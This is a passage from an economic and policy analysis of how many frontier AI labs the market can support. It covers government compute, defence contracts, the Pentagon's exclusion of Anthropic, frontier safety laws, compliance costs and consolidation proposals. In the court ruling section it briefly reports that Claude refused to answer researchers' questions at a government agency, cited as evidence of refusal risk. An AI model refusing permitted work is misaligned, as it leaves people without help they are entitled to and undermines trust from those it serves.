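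The Genesis Mission has more political backing. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and told the Energy Department to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. The department announced more than $320 million of awards that December. It also signed agreements to work with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The order gave the department until August 2026 to show the system working on at least one scientific problem.

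These budgets are tiny beside the cost of a frontier data centre, but some of the machines are not. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to be built with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If the whole machine ran at 40% of that, it would need about two months to match the estimated training compute of Grok 4, the largest run on record at the end of 2025:

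100,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 5 million seconds = 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Britain's Isambard-AI, with 5,448 older Nvidia chips, could perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That would pass the lower compute threshold but fall far short of Grok 4's training compute.

So a government could supply the computing for a training run, but it would have to give one company the use of a national machine for months, and the scientists it was built for would lose access during that time. The company would then need more chips for experiments and for serving customers, and more again the following year, when the leaders would have moved on to larger systems. NAIRR and the Genesis Mission divide their computing time among many projects. That broadens research below the frontier and may help future founders gain experience with large models, but neither programme is designed to produce a new frontier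 lab.

### The defence contracts of 2025

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed contracts with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI the next month. Each was for prototypes of AI systems for military and administrative work. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, but the department committed just under $2 million when it signed the one with OpenAI.

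The Pentagon still favours three of the four suppliers. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI portal, and officials announced on 31 August 2026 that Grok and ChatGPT had joined it (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

The table compares the public programmes with the $38 billion price of a typical one-gigawatt data centre.

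| Programme | Size | Recipients | Status | Share of $38bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $2.6bn over six years, as proposed | university researchers and teachers | pilot since 2024; bids for a permanent centre invited in 2025 | 7% |
| Genesis Mission | first awards of $0.32bn | mainly national laboratories and their partners | first demonstration due August 2026 | 1% |
| Defence contracts | up to $0.8bn in total | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic excluded in 2026 | 2% |
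| UK Sovereign AI | up to £0.5bn | British AI companies, including Ineffable | investing | 2% |

Even a contract paid in full would hardly change how many labs can survive. If the government paid every lab $200 million a year, that would cover less than 2% of each lab's fixed cost, using the low estimate of $11.4 billion. Under the earlier formula, the number of labs the market can support would rise by less than 1%.

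Public contracts have created a serious competitor in the space launch industry. In December 2008, when SpaceX was almost out of money, NASA ordered 12 cargo flights from it for $1.6 billion. That was about five times the $300 million or so that NASA later estimated SpaceX had spent developing the Falcon 9, the rocket used for those flights. To do the same for an AI lab, a government would have to promise tens of billions of dollars of purchases.

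### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic had worked on the government's classified networks since June 2024 and said it was the first frontier lab to do so. In its dispute with the Pentagon, the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains.

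The talks failed in February 2026. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk. He made the formal decision on 3 March under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the department notified the company two days later.

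The exclusion put little of Anthropic's revenue from government sales at risk, because agencies provide less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. Losing military contractors was a bigger worry, since many large companies do some work for the Pentagon and might drop Claude everywhere to avoid separating that work from the rest. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that other customers could delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

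The worst possibility was a ban that reached Anthropic's suppliers. In February Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply its chips and provided much of its early capital, are both military contractors, so such a ban could have forced Anthropic out of frontier AI within months. Anthropic replied that the law covered only using Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department. In practice, contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

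Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down the first and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. The law behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage military systems, but the judge found that the Pentagon had used it to retaliate against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

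On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law behind it, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that the government did not have to show hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent. According to Steptoe, the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon argued that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths, and the majority found this concern reasonable.

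The two rulings leave the military ban in place. The Pentagon had set itself a deadline of 30 September to stop using Anthropic's products, and Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) reported that it was close to moving its classified work to other suppliers. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

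Anthropic's revenue rose throughout the dispute, reaching $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). The figures in Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, when the exclusion began, and $11.5 billion in the second.

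Investors also remained willing to buy Anthropic's shares. In November it sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, above its planned range. It sold another $26 billion of shares privately to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bringing the total raised to about $105 billion, based on the figures in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). All three companies sell to the US government, yet the designation evidently didn't deter them.

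Even so, Anthropic's revenue might have grown faster without the exclusion. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned investors of possible "material revenue losses" from these events. Anthropic was also unusually able to withstand exclusion, because demand for Claude Code, its programming tool, was growing so quickly. A start-up that earned half its income from the Pentagon might not survive the same order.

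The government's power over AI companies extends well beyond its role as a customer. To comply with the export restrictions of June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including Americans, until the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions. Losing the Pentagon as a customer affected a small share of Anthropic's sales, but a long ban on its best models would have put most of its business at risk.

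### Several suppliers or a closed group

The 2025 contracts support the view that military procurement helps maintain competition. The Pentagon gave four labs the same contract ceiling, and one of them, xAI, was only two years old. A military buyer has good reason to want several suppliers, because any one may fail, raise its prices or refuse a task. When the Pentagon decided to stop using Claude, it could turn to three other companies it had already signed.

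The opposing view is that these contracts protect the companies that already have them. A lab must pay for staff with security clearances and approved computer systems before it can earn anything from secret work. Even labs with contracts can wait a long time. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with only Gemini, and Grok and ChatGPT joined almost nine months later. Larger labs can also hire people who know the customer. OpenAI's lead for national security strategy, Caroline Zier, was previously deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

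The appeals court's ruling adds a political risk. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could now exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operations. Yet OpenAI says its contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, which sounds close to the limits Anthropic wanted. The wording may differ in ways that matter to the Pentagon. But if a small lab can't tell in advance which limits will get it excluded, it has more reason to avoid military work altogether.

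So far, defence procurement has mostly chosen among labs that were already at or near the frontier, and the sums are too small to change the number of frontier labs. It could matter more to start-ups, which would benefit from a few million dollars and a demanding customer. The cheapest way to help them would be to let them use secure systems that the government has already approved. Anthropic reached classified networks partly through Amazon and the software company Palantir, which had the necessary approvals. A newcomer could do the same, but it would then depend on a larger company for access to its customer.

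## Licences, thresholds and audits: rules that could keep newcomers out

In 2023 some American politicians and executives wanted labs to need government approval to build very capable models, as they do to work with military secrets. Congress has not passed such a law. Three states and the European Union instead require developers to assess, disclose and report risks, with the heaviest duties on the largest models or companies. Complying costs a leading lab a tiny share of its budget, and the state laws exempt most newcomers from the expensive duties.

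### The licensing proposals of 2023

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could withdraw the licence if a company broke safety standards. He also asked for outside audits and said the rules should not slow down small start-ups and open-source developers.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for an AI law. Companies would need a licence from an independent body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep its licence, a company would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. People could also sue the company for harm its models caused.

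Critics objected that OpenAI was asking for a barrier it had already passed. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often end up controlling their own regulation and using it to keep out competitors, a process known as regulatory capture. A licensing agency would have few experts and would probably base its standards on what OpenAI and Google already did. A newcomer would have to meet those standards before it had any revenue. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta gave away its model weights and a licensing agency might have stopped it from doing so.

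The labs' later conduct does not fit the theory well. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Elon Musk, whose xAI was the newest of the large labs, supported it. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

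Anthropic is a better example for the critics. It endorsed California's next bill, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused it of using fear to capture regulators. A company can sincerely believe in a rule and also profit from it, so arguments about motive are rarely conclusive. It is easier to check whom a rule covers and what it costs.

Banking gives some idea of how a licence affects entry, because a new American bank needs a charter to open. More than 100 banks opened in a typical year before 2008, but only a handful did in the five years after the financial crisis, when regulators were much stricter. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2016) used data from earlier decades to estimate how bank openings respond to interest rates and the economy, and found that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation. A licence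 for AI labs might likewise matter less than the supply of capital, although a regulator that refused every application would stop entry altogether.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, concluded that a full licensing system for frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, but that existing export control powers could help the government restrict the spread of models. The export restrictions that took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market in June 2026 worked much like a licence while they lasted.

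### The laws that followed

The table lists the main laws and a voluntary accord that six companies signed in 2026.

| Rule | Who is covered | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500m in yearly revenue | all: a report on each new model, and incident reports within 15 days; large: a public safety framework | January 2026 |
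| New York, RAISE Act | large developers, defined much as in California | safety framework, registration with the state, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | much as in California | safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | developers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | above the threshold: notify the Commission, evaluate and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
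| White House accord | six companies that signed | internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator, a board committee | September 2026, voluntary |

California's heaviest duties apply only to a developer that passes both tests, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The revenue test includes affiliates' revenue for the previous calendar year, so a small lab inside a large company counts as large. The law firm ZwillGen notes that every frontier developer must still publish a report when it releases a new model.

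New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, and California can fine up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Either fine would be small for a leading lab. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at its current rate of sales. A start-up with no sales could still be fined up to €15 million.

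Illinois was the first state to require independent third-party audits of frontier developers. The Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but members of both parties supported the Illinois bill, which passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

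The EU's compute threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses a "systemic risk". A developer can try to rebut it, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable. Caputo expected the threshold to matter more than a mere presumption would, because the Commission's AI office has limited staff and needs a simple cutoff.

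### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on frontier safety. It isn't legally enforceable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

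The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and to stop them from breaking into computer systems. An internal team and an outside evaluator will both check that these controls work and report to an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose its own.

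The accord places no burden on newcomers today, since none of the neolabs signed it, but it could affect them later. The signatories will meet regularly to write standards, which could eventually become law, according to the document. Five of the six compete with one another at or near the frontier, and they have an interest in standards that match what they already do. For example, an independent board committee is routine for Google but awkward for a start-up with 11 employees. The government's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Smaller labs could raise objections during its consultations.

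### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. It has so far declined to do this for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes that order and later proposals from the White House and the FTC, none of which is a statute.

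In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, worked together on a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's wording could displace all three states' frontier laws. In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting.

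The July version has three tiers, set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Each tier covers only companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | any | any | report on each new model; report safety incidents |
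| Large | over $50m | at least $1bn | safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | over $5bn | at least $10bn | continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company with several models could keep selling the others, while a start-up with only one would have no income.

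The bill's future is uncertain because the Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning its pre-emption clause into a "floor", so that states could keep stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may proceed without Obernolte. Governors also want to keep their authority over how people use AI and leave national and international risks to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

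Technology companies argue that one national rulebook would help small firms most. Matt Schruers, who leads a trade group for large technology companies, made this case in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The argument is reasonable for laws on the use of AI, which can apply to businesses of any size. It is much weaker for the three frontier laws, which spare small developers most of the compliance work and closely resemble one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as already a de facto national standard. A lab that has prepared for one will have done much of the work for the others.

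### What compliance costs

Most published estimates of compliance costs concern other AI laws. Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, used four language models to estimate the cost of a proposal to regulate automated decisions that seriously affect people. The result, a rough guess, was $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years, or at most $0.6 million a year. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls compliance-cost estimates "notoriously unreliable".

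A frontier audit may well cost more, so the table below also includes a figure ten times as high, $6 million, which would pay for 15 specialists at $400,000 each. The table uses Anthropic's yearly spending on compute and infrastructure as the leading lab's budget, and what Reflection AI pays to rent chips as the neolab's.

| | Yearly budget | Compliance at $0.6m | Compliance at $6m |
|---|---|---|---|
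| Leading lab | $40bn | 0.0015% | 0.015% |
| Neolab | $1.8bn | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Small developer | $5m | 12% | 120% |

The cost hardly matters to the first two, but it could ruin the third. Fixed costs usually have this effect, which also worries developers of ordinary AI products. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) cites an EU estimate that compliance costs €29,277 a year for a product that costs €170,000 to develop, or 17% of the development cost, and says the estimate is too low. In the paper's simulation, tripling the fixed part of the compliance cost more than doubles a start-up's total bill but raises a larger company's by only a third.

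However, the small developer could not train a model large enough for the frontier laws to apply. At $2 an hour for each H100, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. Even the higher compliance estimate is only about 4% of that, and a company that can afford such a run will have other large expenses. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same general point about a more demanding rule, which would require developers to present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Frontier training is so expensive that the companies covered could probably bear the cost.

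Under the earlier formula, √(S/F), adding $6 million to a yearly fixed cost of $11.4 billion reduces the number of labs the market can support by only about 0.03%.

### What the thresholds change

The difference between the American and European compute thresholds matters more to newcomers than to the leaders. By the end of 2025, thirteen organisations had passed the European threshold, but only two had passed the American one. Thinking Machines' Inkling probably used just enough compute to come under the EU's stricter duties, but that was only about a ninth of the American threshold. A training run at the EU's threshold costs about $14 million at the same chip price, and $6 million in compliance costs would add over 40% to that.

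A fixed compute threshold also covers smaller companies as time passes. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, fixed compliance costs would shrink by more than half each year as a share of the leaders' training costs. But a fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheaper, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes. If computation became four times cheaper, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $35 million. A $6 million compliance bill would be 17% of that, which would be a real burden for a newcomer but trivial for the companies the law was written for.

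Revenue thresholds reduce this problem. Under the state laws, a developer with less than $500 million in sales is exempt from the safety framework and audit requirements, however large its model. Even the leading lab can be exempt, since Anthropic's revenue was well below that threshold when it took the top score from OpenAI in early 2024. As long as SSI sold nothing, it would be exempt from the state requirements and stay in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, however much it spent. These exemptions make entry easier, but they are strange in a safety law because a model can be dangerous before anyone pays for it.

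The FRONTIER Act's $50 million test would affect some other well-funded newcomers sooner than the state laws do. Reflection's chip rent alone would exceed $1 billion in seven months, so once it had trained a large enough model it would need only modest sales to qualify. The timetable would also favour existing firms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give companies that already qualify a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor, but would give later entrants 90 days. A start-up might struggle to find an auditor that quickly, since the bill requires auditors to have experience with frontier safety and no financial tie to the developer.

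Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's total spending on AI research or compute as the trigger for regulation. They argue that training compute is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's small o1-mini model, for example, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. They also expect disputes over what counts as training compute, such as failed runs or the compute used to generate training examples. Companies would have a reason to stay just below a compute threshold, which would give regulators cause to inspect them. A spending test would exempt a small team that finds a cheaper way to train, the kind of newcomer that could most change the industry, but the cheaper method might be just as risky.

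It is unclear whether a start-up that slightly modifies someone else's very large open model would count as a frontier developer, and the answer could affect many more companies. The FRONTIER Act would count later fine-tuning as part of a model's compute, and California's law does the same, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. A court might therefore add the original developer's compute to the start-up's, though the start-up would then face only the lighter duties. Clear wording would solve this without reducing safety, since the original developer already reports on the model.

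### Evidence from Europe's data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since May 2018, is the best-studied case of a technology rule that may have helped large firms. It restricts how companies collect and share personal data and applies to businesses of nearly every size.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside suppliers for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, GDPR, began, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted longer in advertising, where regulators were most active.

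The strongest evidence about entry comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022), which studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. GDPR applies to any app with European users, so the researchers had few unaffected apps for comparison, and other changes in 2018 could explain part of the fall.

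*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) had a better comparison group. It measured how investment in EU technology start-ups changed relative to American ones over the same period. The number of deals in Europe fell by about 18%, and the average deal shrank by about 40%. But the data covered only about four months under the new law, and investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it.

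These studies make it plausible that regulation can protect large technology companies, but the GDPR is a poor comparison for frontier AI laws. An app developer with a few thousand dollars in revenue had to follow the GDPR, while the frontier laws exempt anyone who can't spend tens or hundreds of millions on a training run. The GDPR also restricted a source of income for the many small companies that relied on sharing data with advertisers, whereas a safety framework doesn't stop a lab from selling its model. The studies are more relevant to the EU's lower compute threshold and to any future law without exemptions, since those would affect companies for which a few million dollars matters.

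### Trust, security and liability

Rules can also help a newcomer win customers. A bank can't easily judge whether an unknown lab's model is safe, so it may choose OpenAI or Google because they are familiar. An independent audit gives the unknown lab evidence to show the bank. Software start-ups already pay for voluntary security audits, known as SOC 2 reports, because corporate customers ask for them. A small lab exempt from Illinois's law might still commission an audit. Audits would help newcomers most if auditors used the same tests for every lab, which the White House accord doesn't require.

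Delays could cost companies much more than audits. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to advanced models for a month before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The median lead at the top of the ECI has lasted about seven weeks, so a compulsory 90-day wait could use up a lab's entire lead. A lab could shorten the delay by sharing the model while it finished its own tests. A company with an earlier model to sell can still afford to wait, but a newcomer may be paying $150 million a month for chips and earning nothing.

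Security requirements could be expensive too. Current laws mostly require labs to explain how they protect their model weights. Requiring protection against foreign intelligence services would mean guarded buildings, background checks and perhaps separate networks. If that added 10% to every lab's yearly fixed cost, there would be about 5% fewer labs according to the formula, a far larger effect than that of any audit. A lab that rents its chips would also need the company it rents from to comply. And a rule that required labs to keep their weights secret would end the current business plans of Reflection and Thinking Machines, which give theirs away.

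The Institute for Law & AI has published proposals to hold developers strictly liable for some kinds of AI harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, and to make insurance compulsory for certain uses. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, the expected cost is $50 million a year, more than eight times the higher estimate for compliance. A start-up worth $2 billion can't lose more than it has, so liability alone would cost it only about $2 million a year on average. Liability without insurance can therefore favour small labs, because they couldn't compensate their victims for most of the damage.

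Compulsory insurance would remove that advantage. An insurer would charge at least $50 million a year for full cover, and probably much more because nobody knows the true odds. The $50 million minimum is about 0.1% of Anthropic's compute budget and nearly 3% of Reflection's. It is also more than a third of the cost of one training run at the American threshold, so a lab that could barely afford such a run might decide against it.

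## Proposals to reduce the number on purpose

Some proposals are meant to limit the number of labs. Licences, audits and compulsory insurance might also push some labs out, but only as a side effect. Some supporters of a limit want the United States to pool its resources and reach human-level AI before China, while others fear that companies racing one another will neglect safety.

### From a national project to an agreed pace

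The best-known proposal comes from the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. The commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would give the project's supplies a DX rating, the top priority in a system that makes manufacturers fill certain government orders first.

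The commission's recommendation doesn't call for the labs to merge. Even the original Manhattan Project relied on many contractors, such as DuPont and Union Carbide. The plan would probably strengthen the labs that won contracts and hold back the rest. For example, if Nvidia had to fill the project's orders first, a start-up with the money for a cluster could still wait months for its chips.

A single Western project would go much further. The most detailed analysis of the idea, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought, 2024), defines centralisation as merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. One organisation would then carry out the main training runs, although other companies could still adapt its models and sell them.

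Nationalisation would change who owns the labs but could leave several of them running. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left to oligarchs. SoylentNews reports that Sam Altman has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he did not think this very likely. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major technological revolution prompts much the same arguments for political control.

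The state can also gain control gradually. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that governments are already doing so through shareholdings, contracts and national-security vetoes. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can oblige a company to accept government contracts. According to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, when the government wanted Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, it used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice.

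Full nationalisation would probably lead to mergers, because a government that owned all the labs would have little reason to pay for five versions of the same research. A 5% stake would not cause any labs to close. Nationalisation might also drive out staff. Researchers who did not want to work for the state could start new labs, as the Amodeis did when they left OpenAI, unless the law also stopped private companies from training large models.

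The mildest proposals keep the labs separate but limit how fast they advance. Davidson and Hadshar mention one version, in which a central body would have to approve the training of any significantly more capable model.

| Proposal | What would happen to existing labs | Who could train frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| National programme | leading companies get contracts and priority for supplies | several contractors, and others if they can get chips |
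| One Western project | labs merge, or all but the leader stop | one organisation |
| Nationalisation | the state takes some or all of the shares | one lab or several, as the state decides |
| Agreed pace | labs stay separate and accept common limits | the participants, and anyone the limits don't cover |

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical argument for having fewer labs. In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30%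 chance of disaster.

Differences in skill usually decide the race when μ is large, so a team gains little by neglecting safety, but cutting precautions can easily change who wins when μ is small.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

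Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team. But the team also adds a risk of ε to the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

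With more teams, each one is less likely to win and so has less to lose from taking risks, and cutting safety still improves its chance of winning by as much as before. Enmity and the number of teams appear in the model only multiplied together, so halving enmity does as much good as halving the number of teams.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. When every capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but its lead over the second team limits its safety level, which equals that lead divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1.

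The table shows the risk of disaster that the formulas give when enmity is 0.5.

| What teams know about capability | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 6 | 5 teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Adding teams never reduces the risk when teams know either no one's capability or everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams raises the risk if capability matters little but lowers it if capability matters a lot. When capability matters a lot, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

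Knowledge of capability also raises the risk, so the teams are safest without it. Private knowledge is riskier than public knowledge at μ = 1, but less risky at μ = 6.

Frontier labs usually publish test results when they release a model, so the bottom row is probably closest to their situation, although they can hide what they have not released. In that row, five teams are more dangerous than two at every value of μ. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. A single team would be safest in their model, because it would have nobody to race and so no reason to give up any safety.

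However, the model leaves out most of the arguments for having several labs. In the model, customers never prefer a safer product, and labs never learn from each other's safety research. There is also only one race with one winner, whereas the lead on the ECI changes often. The model also counts any AI that works as a success, even if its owner uses it to seize power.

### The arguments about a single Western project

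Forethought considers three effects of centralisation: on racing, on the concentration of power and on information security.

A single project would have no Western competitor, so its managers would be under less pressure to cut corners. But teams inside one project may still race for chips, promotion and credit. A government may even want them to compete, as the United States did in 1952 when it opened a second nuclear-weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to compete with the one at Los Alamos. Regulation could also restrain separate companies, and competition gives them reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a single project would reduce racing in the West, but perhaps not by much.

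The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the labs' chips might increase the American lead, and a larger lead would allow the US project to slow down when its systems became dangerous. By Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, the five American labs with frontier compute together had the equivalent of at least 4.2 million H100s, about 2.4 times what OpenAI had alone and roughly twice the total for all of China. But a one-off gain of 2.4 times equals only about eight to ten months of growth at the rate Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending has been rising.

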